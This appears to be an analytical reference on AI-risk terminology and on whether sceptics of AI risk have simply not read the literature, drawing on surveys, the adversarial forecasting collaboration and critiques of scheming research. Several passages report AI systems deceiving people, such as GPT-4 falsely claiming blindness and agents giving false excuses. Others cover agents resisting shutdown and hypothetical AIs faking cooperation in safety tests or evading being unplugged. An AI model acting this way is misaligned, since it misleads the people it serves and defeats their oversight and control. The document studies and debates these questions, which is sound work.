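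The term "outside view" is imprecise. Its users disagree about clear cases, and it excludes very little. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He complained that the good reputation of one method had spread to all the others called by the same name. Someone who says "On the outside view, an AI catastrophe is unlikely" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea weird. Kokotajlo asked people to drop the term and name the method they were using.

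Yudkowsky predicted that people would then describe whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting". To prevent this, he proposed a rule that if the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. Another reader had rarely found "outside view" confusing, because people usually made clear which kind they meant, and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". That may be enough in conversation, where a listener can ask, but it does not help a critic reading an old forum post. Many outside critics rely on arguments of this type, such as pointing to the long history of failed predictions of doom.

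### Inner alignment

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" in 2019. Developers train an AI system to score well on some objective. The trained system may itself search for the actions that best achieve a goal, and Hubinger and colleagues called a system that does this a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making its goal match the training objective. They contrasted this with outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the developers want.

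The 2019 definition excludes any system that doesn't search in this way. But researchers soon used the term "mesa-optimizer" more widely. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Many people would call this a failure of inner alignment. Under the 2019 definition, it is one only if the agent was searching for ways to get keys, and we can't tell that from its behaviour alone.

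Hubinger tried to clear up the confusion in 2020. He kept "inner alignment" for systems that search internally and used "objective robustness" for the broader question of whether a system's behaviour still serves the training objective in new situations. In 2021 Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco described two competing uses of these terms, one focused on a system's internal goal and the other on how its behaviour generalises. Researchers now often call the broader problem "goal misgeneralization", which avoids the question of what is happening inside the system.

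These clarifications matter to an outside critic who hears that experiments have demonstrated inner misalignment. That claim is true in the broad sense of the term, but experiments like the one with the keys do not establish it in the narrow sense. "Inner alignment" is precise and neutral only when a writer says which definition applies.

### Existential risk

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition is similar. Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia. Both definitions exclude a war that kills a billion people if humanity eventually recovers.

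One member of the effective altruism movement collected examples of people misusing the movement's own terms where ordinary words would have worked better. Some used "existential risk" to mean only extinction, and others used it for any global catastrophe. People also used "unilateralist's curse" for the danger that somebody will be careless or malicious. The term describes how well-meaning people who each act on their own judgement will do a harmful thing too often, because only one of them has to overestimate its benefits.

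The definition of "existential risk" contains a moral judgement in the word "desirable". Someone who thinks wiser machines would be worthy successors to humanity could expect them to replace people and still deny that this would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad mentions this as one way to reject the last premise of Carlsmith's argument. The term is precise enough to be replaced with its definition, but people who mean extinction should use the word "extinction".

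| Term | Do users agree about clear cases? | Does it exclude something? | Does the argument survive the definition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if people keep the three claims apart | Passes |
| Outside view | No | Very little | Often not | Fails |
| Inner alignment | No | Yes, in the 2019 sense | Only if the writer gives the definition | Passes with a stated definition |
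| Existential risk | In formal definitions, but not always in use | Yes | Yes, but with a visible moral judgement | Passes |

### Scheming AIs and talking apes

A precise term can still be unfair. "Murderer" has a clear meaning, but a judge who called the defendant one throughout a trial would be taking sides. Critics make a similar complaint about "scheming", which researchers use for an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

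Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. All twelve worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and said those risks should be taken seriously. The ape research caused great excitement at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This looked like a new phrase, though Washoe could also have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs asking repeatedly for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, and funding for the research collapsed.

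Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers have also relied too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story usually omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In some experiments, researchers gave a system conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to allow a shutdown, and then reported that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a system told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed.

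They also object to words that imply beliefs and intentions. One paper claimed that language models "often know when they are being evaluated" because they could tell which transcripts came from tests. But this ability doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself, just as sorting photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't show that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors. Another paper used forms of "pretend" 137 times, although it is unclear what pretending means for a system that can take on any number of characters. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a system to an actor who is willing to betray friends on stage, which reveals little about the actor's own wishes.

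A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed most of the criticism and agreed that the field needed better controls, but firmly rejected the objections to its language. The researcher argued that avoiding such words would make the papers much harder for the public to understand, with almost no scientific benefit. The researcher also used the comparison with an actor to defend the language, arguing that if a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, it is reasonable to describe them. People who use a chatbot mostly deal with one such character, the default assistant, so its behaviour matters for safety whatever produces it. Another commenter added that strategic deception means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver does not, so nobody can define it without mentioning beliefs.

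Even if a model is only playing a role, it could do real damage with access to a company's computers. But a word like "scheming" also suggests that the behaviour will continue in other situations, which researchers have to show separately. The best defence of the vocabulary is therefore an experiment in which it helps researchers predict something that a plainer description would miss.

In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents represented employees dividing up work in a simulated company. Alice privately wanted to avoid Bob, and her agent was offered another meeting at the time she would have had to meet him. Some agents accepted it and then told colleagues that Alice was busy. When the experimenters removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked to move the other meeting instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the excuse in 8 of 10 runs, while three of the five models tested did so in 2 or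 fewer. The comparison justifies the word "excuse", because agents usually treated the appointment as an obstacle only when they had a motive to do so.

Other results in the same study are harder to describe in ordinary words. In the main experiment, agents made 41 false claims. In 20 cases, the agent had acknowledged a problem with the claim in its written reasoning, and in 12 of those 20, it then reasoned that the claim was true. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve "deception" for a system that keeps an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else, and it is hard to say whether these agents did that.

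Researchers also use the same word for different things. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare two tests of "situational awareness", one of tasks on a Linux computer and the other mostly of written questions. They also rescored one set of AI answers for "misalignment", changing only the AI judge and the scoring rules, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They want researchers to match their evidence to their claims, but not to abandon human-like terms. For example, the claim that a system misled somebody needs less evidence than the claim that it intended to.

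Some researchers use "scheming" in a stricter sense than their readers might guess. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn (2025) said the main worry was future systems with coherent goals pursued across many situations. "Current models don't really do this", he said, so he and his colleagues measured covert actions as a substitute. Yet he had also co-written a paper called "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming". The two statements are compatible because "in-context" refers to goals that a system picks up from its instructions or surroundings, but few people outside the field would know that. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents instead of staged ones, accepts several criticisms of the experiments but still finds the behaviour concerning.

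*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) uses the term "glosslighting" for when a speaker uses a familiar word that suggests something impressive or human, but can retreat to a narrow technical definition when somebody objects. One of the paper's examples is "alignment", which suggests harmony with human values but in practice often means doing well on a much narrower measure, such as a model of which answers people prefer. This criticism applies to AI companies at least as much as to people who fear extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Ibrahim and Cheng that found human-like descriptions becoming more common in computer science abstracts generally.

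Critics' terms are not always neutral either. LaCroix and colleagues call double meanings "strategic" even when the speaker does not intend to deceive, and "glosslighting" sounds like "gaslighting", a form of psychological abuse. A reader who saw these terms without their definitions would think the accusation more serious than it is.

### The wording of a survey

Loaded wording can also affect who answers a question. In January 2024 the research organisation AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, out of about 20,000 it had invited. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates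 Apocalyptic Risks*) that many were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich wanted careful analysis of particular risks and did not think most respondents were doing any.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was important to find out whether AI researchers were worried about extinction, and that at least one survey should ask. She is right that a survey can't measure opinions about extinction without mentioning it. But if researchers who reject the survey's perspective decline to answer, the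 results will underrepresent their views. We can't tell from one refusal how often this happened. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored her invitation only because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work.

A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed mentioned existential risk. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, misinformation for 8.8% and malicious use for 10.6%. Answers could fall under more than one heading.

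Karanam's survey cannot show that researchers are unconcerned about extinction, although its subtitle is "Our survey suggests not". A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The two surveys asked different questions, and their results do not conflict. An open question also leaves the difficult choice of words to the people who sort the answers. Karanam's table defines existential risk as the fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", which is broader than extinction and broader than Bostrom's definition. Many respondents also used the everyday word "misuse" without saying who would misuse AI or how, so that term might fail the precision test as badly as "outside view".

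### When outsiders adopt a term

A community that carefully defines a term cannot control how others later use it. Bostrom used "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every area. On September 29, 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). The term can therefore refer both to a hypothetical machine that might overpower humanity and to a program that sorts an agency's mail. A critic who tells a federal official that superintelligence is decades away may now seem to be denying that such programs already exist.

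## Do sceptics disagree because they have not done the reading?

Roman Yampolskiy claims that many sceptics of AI risk do not know the literature. If he is right, sceptics should know less about the arguments than worried people do, and they should grow more worried as they learn more. Most surveys test only the first prediction. The few studies that followed people while they learned suggest that a good explanation can affect someone's views, but also that people who understand each other's arguments well can still disagree enormously.

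### What AI experts know

Severin Field tested the first consequence in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey that found a link between familiarity and concern. Field emailed 1,090 people with either a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Only 111 people, about 10%, replied, and Field warns that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

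Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Every average Field reports for the safety group's beliefs is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered those questions.

Field asked people how well they knew four AI safety terms, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The terms were "alignment", "instrumental convergence", "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and "coherent extrapolated volition" (the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

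| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Know a little | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

The paper's abstract misstates the most striking of these results. It puts the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence at only 21%, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and an unknown part of the remaining 63% had heard the term without learning what it meant. So at least 37% had heard of it, and possibly many more. The discussion section repeats the mistake, so readers could easily think experts know less than their answers show.

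The corrected figures still support part of Yampolskiy's diagnosis. Among academics, 70% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and Yudkowsky assumes that readers of *AGI Ruin* know what the term means. An insider could fairly complain if one of these academics criticised that essay without looking the term up.

But people can know an idea without knowing its name. Field also asked about machine learning terms, and 43% of the experts had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them do roughly this for a living, so unfamiliarity with the term is not evidence that they can't train a model.

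### How strong is the link with scepticism?

Field next asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI on a scale of 1 to 5, including that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". People who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less with this statement. The correlation was −0.23, and squaring it shows that differences in familiarity went along with about 5% of the variation in agreement. Field concludes that unfamiliarity is "strongly correlated" with lower concern, which overstates this result.

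However, 5% can sound smaller than it is. If half of all experts knew the term and half thought the risks were overstated, a correlation of −0.23 would mean that 61.5% of those who did not know the term thought so, compared with 38.5% of those who did. That difference is worth explaining, but many experts would still be sceptical despite knowing the term, or worried without knowing it. The estimate is also rough because there were only 111 respondents, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

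Another of Field's comparisons looks more dramatic but rests on a small group. Of the about 25 people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% (three or four people) agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

A more serious problem is that Field pooled the safety researchers with everyone else. They presumably know the vocabulary because it is part of their job, and few people choose that job if they think the risks are overstated. Even a small group like this can create a correlation across the whole sample. Suppose safety researchers make up 8% of respondents, and on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 they score 2.4 points higher than the rest. On the question of whether risks are overstated, Field found them about 1.7 points lower. Suppose also that familiarity has a standard deviation of 1.3 (the one for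 the belief was 1.19), and that among all the other experts familiarity and belief have nothing to do with each other. The correlation in the pooled sample would be

r = −(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19.

The familiarity figures in this example are assumptions, so it does not prove that the link disappears outside the safety field, but it does show that a handful of safety professionals could account for most of the link. Recalculating the correlation without those professionals would take a few minutes and would be much more informative about sceptics.

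Even a strong link between knowledge and worry among the other experts could be a selection effect, as could agreement among people who finish a reading list. Having a friend in the field could also make someone both better informed and more worried.

In the same survey, Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the rest, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which represent how a set of variables depend on one another. A sceptic could therefore say that worried people are worried because *they* have not done the reading. The claim that sceptics disagree for that reason calls for the same caution as this one.

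### Agreement without the vocabulary

In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which may be the survey's most useful result for this dispute. The statement is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though "drives" that emerge spontaneously sound more like instincts. Since 63% of respondents knew next to nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", and the two figures add up to 114%, at least 14% accepted the idea while knowing next to nothing about the term, if the same people answered both questions.

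The average answers, where 5 means strong agreement, show where safety researchers and other experts part company.

| Statement, in shortened form | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
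| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The groups hold similar views on self-preservation, the premise that the unfamiliar term refers to. They disagree much more about whether people could still switch such a system off and how soon anyone needs to care. Teaching the term to an academic who already partly accepts the premise would probably not resolve either disagreement. The averages for safety researchers are imprecise, but gaps of more than 1.6 points on a five-point scale are hard to attribute to chance.

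"Sceptic" also covers people with quite different views. While 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% held both opinions. The two are compatible, since someone can think that Yudkowsky exaggerates and still want more people working on the problem. Field takes the 77% as support for the view that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from rejecting the premises. It could equally mean that many experts accept a milder version of the case and have thought-out reasons for not accepting the stronger one.

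Some of the written answers contain real objections that a reader could still hold after learning every term in Field's list. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current language models have no motivations of their own. The respondent meant that a system could be very intelligent without pursuing anything, which is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom is known for arguing with the same geometric metaphor. Others thought that people who talk about rogue AI overlook companies that misuse it, or the slow harm that fake news and inequality do to society.

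### Thinking more and worrying more

The AI Impacts survey of October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is far larger. It measured how much researchers said they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, instead of which words they knew. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median 9% chance that AI will cause human extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little".

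Researchers who said they had thought more about the question gave higher estimates, which fits Yampolskiy's diagnosis. But those who said they had barely considered it still gave extinction a 5% chance, which is higher than a dismissive sceptic would be expected to give. If more thought does raise estimates from 5% to 9%, the effect is much smaller than insiders might hope, since Nate Soares put the risk of catastrophe at 77% or more.

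Grace and colleagues also report a much bigger difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table in the same paper gives the median probability of an extremely bad outcome as 5% for both groups. If 71% of a group give answers above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%. The two tables therefore cannot both be right if they describe the same answers, and the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

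Grace and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from the link, whatever its size, because it too could be a selection effect. They had 1,734 respondents in these two groups, about sixteen times as many as Field had altogether, but the larger sample does not rule out a selection effect.

### Readers of the Sequences in 2011

Neither survey asked whether people had read the Sequences, but LessWrong's own survey of 1,090 users did. *2011 Survey Results* reports that 15.3% had read about three-quarters of the essays and 23.2% had read almost all of them. Only 16.5% of users named unfriendly AI as the existential risk they feared most, slightly fewer than the 17.8% who named an engineered pandemic.

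Alexander Kruel, who had asked the Singularity Institute for a summary in 2010, later used these figures to argue that the reading might not be worth the effort. He suggested that if 38.5% of users had read most of the Sequences and only 16.5% feared AI most, the essays could not be very convincing on the subject.

The two percentages describe the whole sample, so anywhere from none to all of the 180 people who named AI could have been among the 420 keenest readers. Even if all of them were, 57% of the keenest readers had read most of the Sequences without naming AI as their greatest fear. Kruel's figures therefore show that many people who read the essays were still more worried about something else, or at least unwilling to name AI, but not that they rejected the argument. A person can think AI is very dangerous and a pandemic is more so, and one participant in the discussion held roughly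 that position.

Another user analysed the answers of 822 respondents and measured their attachment to the community by how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been there, and how many votes their posts had received. More attached respondents were more likely to name unfriendly AI, to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and to prefer polyamory to monogamy. The Sequences argue for many worlds, but the preference for polyamory looks more like something people pick up from a community or already have when they join. Attachment to a group evidently goes with many opinions, and reading is only one possible reason. Defenders of the forum could also complain that critics would have objected to any result. One user remarked that people would have called it groupthink if 83.5% had named AI instead of 16.5%.

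Kruel illustrates both sides of the dispute. He admitted that he had read perhaps 30 of the essays. He had found no flaws in them but felt sure that there were large ones. By another user's count, he had written 82 posts on LessWrong in the previous eighteen months. Insiders who thought he should read more before posting again had a point.

The LessWrong member who had run the survey had once held views like Kruel's and had changed them after reading the Sequences. The member politely told Kruel that the simplest explanation for their disagreement was that he was making the same mistake. When Kruel asked which essays had changed the member's mind, the member looked through the list and was surprised to find none that would have done so directly. The member suggested that the change might have come from noticing that a very clever person believed the claim, from becoming better at considering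 unlikely ideas, or from a gradual shift in outlook.

This is one person's memory, but it bears on the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they did the reading. Someone persuaded by a particular argument can pass it on for a critic to examine, but a reader who changed their mind because hundreds of essays raised their opinion of the author doesn't have much to show a sceptic.

### Five minutes of reading, or a conversation

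Testing the second consequence means following people while they learn. Field tried this on a small scale by asking respondents the belief questions before and after they read one of four randomly assigned short texts. Three were warnings about technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts very rapid progress. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

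Respondents moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible. Field sees the lack of movement as a sign that experts have stable and coherent worldviews, and adds that people may be defensive. But each text took less than five minutes to read. Only 87 people reached the texts, about 22 for each, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment shows that a magazine-length warning does not convert many experts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of spending forty hours reading the Sequences.

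One respondent complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. More background reading would answer these complaints only if it contained the kind of evidence these readers accept.

A conversation may do more than reading. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Of those interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates explained the arguments in ordinary language, using the example of an AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit. The AI notices that its plans fail if it is shut down, so it starts leaving inconvenient details out of its memos.

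In response, 55 of the 97 said at some point that the alignment argument was valid, and 55 said the same about the argument that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Prior familiarity made some difference, but most newcomers also accepted the alignment argument once it was explained to them. About 63% of those who had already heard of AI alignment accepted it, compared with roughly 53% (30 people) of those who had not.

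The newcomers' agreement is good evidence that a researcher can follow the basic case without the vocabulary or extensive reading. It is weaker evidence of how convincing the case is. Gates counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, even if they took it back later, and people may be more agreeable in a friendly interview than in an anonymous survey. Agreeing that an argument is valid is also a much weaker position than expecting a catastrophe.

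Those who rejected the arguments usually gave reasons. Some said that developers would not design a system's objective so badly, or that people supervising the system would catch the problem. Others expected engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or pointed out that human employees have their own goals too and society copes. LessWrong's regulars have replies to all of these. But an expert who has just heard the argument and responds that testing would catch the fault has noticed the relevant step and disagrees with it.

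Five or six months later, Gates asked 86 of the researchers whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who answered, 42 said that it had, and 12 said that it had led them to do something new at work. Surprisingly, the effect was more common among people who had not accepted the alignment argument (about 60%) than among those who had (45%). A lasting effect might not mean more worry, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who were not interviewed. Still, about half of those who answered remembered one conversation as having affected their beliefs, which is stronger evidence of an effect than Field found with texts.

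### Which reading?

People who tell critics to "do the reading" usually mean texts that they themselves found convincing. In a pilot study published in December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested whether outsiders like the same texts. They gave introductory material on AI safety to 28 randomly selected machine learning researchers, who rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

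The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers. They liked Jacob Steinhardt's series "More Is Different for AI" best, followed by a talk by Gates about the interviews. The bottom three, in descending order, were talks or essays by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith. Gates described all three as popular among effective altruists. Readers complained of philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted more experimental evidence.

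Carlsmith's last place is some evidence against the hope that careful restatement will win over experts. Splitting the argument into separate premises makes it easier to criticise, but not necessarily more enjoyable to read. The researchers also saw only the first 37 minutes of a talk, not the written report.

A commenter pointed out another limitation of the ranking. Gates and Burns measured how much people liked a text, not whether it made them take the risk more seriously, so an article on an unrelated subject could have ranked first. Steinhardt's series says little about AI risk until its last part, and it may have done well partly because it gave readers less to object to.

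The study does undermine the inference that a sceptic who gives up on the recommended reading lacks interest in the question, since the cause may be the choice of text. The reading list that a LessWrong moderator suggested to rejected authors in 2023 was mostly writing by and for the community, roughly the kind these researchers liked least.

### Eight weeks of argument

The strongest test so far is an "adversarial collaboration" that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy,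 which paid for the project.

For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, more than an average reader would need to read all the original posts of the Sequences. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Afterwards, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

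They were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered theirs. After 80 hours, the typical sceptic's estimate had changed by 0.02 percentage points. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

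Too little reading is a poor explanation for why these sceptics, at least, disagree. They had put in two weeks of full-time work and could state the case against their own view. A defender might answer that superforecasters lack the technical background to appreciate that case, but this is a different objection, and it would also disqualify many readers who found the Sequences convincing.

The result does not show that the sceptics were right. People can understand a sound argument and still give it too little weight, and the concerned participants also kept most of their confidence after hearing the other side. The result is also weak evidence about typical sceptics, because the institute chose participants for their strong disagreement and so probably selected those least likely to be persuaded. A machine learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might change their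 view far more in the first hour than a superforecaster does in eighty hours.

The participants' views changed little, and they still disagreed about how soon AI systems would far surpass people at everything that matters, how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected broader differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A reading list can explain each step of the argument for AI risk, but someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments will not necessarily trust this one more after reading it.

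The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find that a system could operate on its own and resist attempts to deactivate it. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by around 5%. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, most of the dispute would last for years even as they learned new facts about AI.

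The two sides were much closer when asked about the chance of any severe harm, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Some sceptics considered their own low estimates for this century alarmingly high. An insider would be wrong to assume that they had never grasped why AI might be dangerous.

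### How old the evidence is

Familiarity with these ideas has probably grown since most of this research was done. In early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, 67% knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The two studies used different samples and questions, and Field's sample included safety researchers, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

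Newer figures from the largest series of surveys have been slow to appear. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon". Publicity about AI incidents in 2026 may have introduced many researchers to the idea of a system that evades human control, whether or not they learned the community's name for it.

Repeating Field's survey now would show whether scepticism has fallen as familiarity has risen, but the cause would be hard to identify because AI systems have also become far more capable. An expert who is more worried in 2026 than in 2023 may have been persuaded by what the systems did rather than by reading.

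## When critics are told they have misunderstood, have they?

After eight weeks of argument, the forecasters who doubted AI risk could summarise the case for it well, so nobody could fairly say they had misunderstood it. Most critics get no such chance to show what they know. They publish an objection, and a defender replies that they have misunderstood. The defender may be right, but someone struggling to answer a sound objection might reply the same way.

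Four questions help to tell these situations apart. They are this reference's own test, not an established one.

- Does the reply restate the objection in words that the critic accepts? Otherwise it may answer something the critic never wrote.
- Does the reply name the premise that the critic misread? "Read the Sequences" does not.
- Does the defender cite a text, older than the objection, that already contains the premise in its corrected form? Otherwise the defender may have changed the argument since, perhaps without noticing.
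- Does the objection fail once the critic has the premise right? People can misdescribe a book and still have found a gap in it.

### "We can just unplug it"

The simplest objection to AI risk is that people control the electricity computers need. In a 1951 radio talk, long before the forums existed, Alan Turing considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments".

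The standard answer is that a system which chooses actions for their results has a reason to prevent a shutdown, and to behave well until nobody can shut it down. The objection overlooks this because it assumes the machine will do nothing while people decide what to do with it. Bostrom included self-preservation among the convergent goals in his 2012 paper, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he described an AI that cooperates in its safety tests because it is still too weak to do anything else. He added a harder case, in which the AI really is trying to make its sponsor happy, so there is no scheming for anyone to catch beforehand. It becomes dangerous once it is clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job more reliably.

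The reply to the objection that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI assumes a very capable machine. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a free introduction to the argument, describes the leading companies' goal as AI that can do anything a person can, from theoretical physics to handling delicate social situations. Such a system could plan ways to avoid being unplugged. Critics who doubt that anyone will build such a system are raising a different objection.

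Even such a system may be unable to avoid shutdown, just as most prisoners have a reason to escape but stay in prison. People who rely on unplugging it have to notice the danger, agree to act, and shut down every copy. If they have a 90% chance at each stage, they will manage all three about 73% of the time. The real chances could be better or worse, depending on computers and companies, and a critic can have well-informed views about both without knowing any of the jargon.

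Bensinger, drawing on a conversation with a MIRI colleague, gives a reason to doubt that people would act. People spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer. Then companies hurried to connect their strongest systems to the internet, and the debate had little to do with what happened. A company that earns most of its income from a system might also hesitate to switch it off because of a few worrying signs.

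Critics can also reply with evidence from existing systems. Matthew Barnett pointed out in 2023 that language models could explain what an off switch does but did not try to keep themselves running. One of his opponents answered that the warnings were about systems that pursue long-term goals, which these models hardly did. Barnett replied that if safe and useful systems allow people to shut them down, companies can just build those. His opponent doubted that anyone knew how to keep a system from resisting shutdown once it was trained to pursue difficult goals over long periods. Companies have since begun selling AI agents that work on long tasks, so we can now learn more about this from experience than we could in 2023.

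The standard answer therefore passes the test for people who have never considered that a machine might act to prevent its own shutdown. They would probably accept the restatement, and their objection fails as it stands. Critics who grant that an AI would have the motive but doubt that it would have the means have not misunderstood anything, so it would be a mistake to give them the same answer again.

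### What GPT-4 could show about older warnings

The best-documented dispute about misunderstanding centred on Barnett, who later co-wrote the November 2025 essay calling the case for doom unfalsifiable. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should think alignment somewhat easier than they once had. He pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, not just what they literally said.

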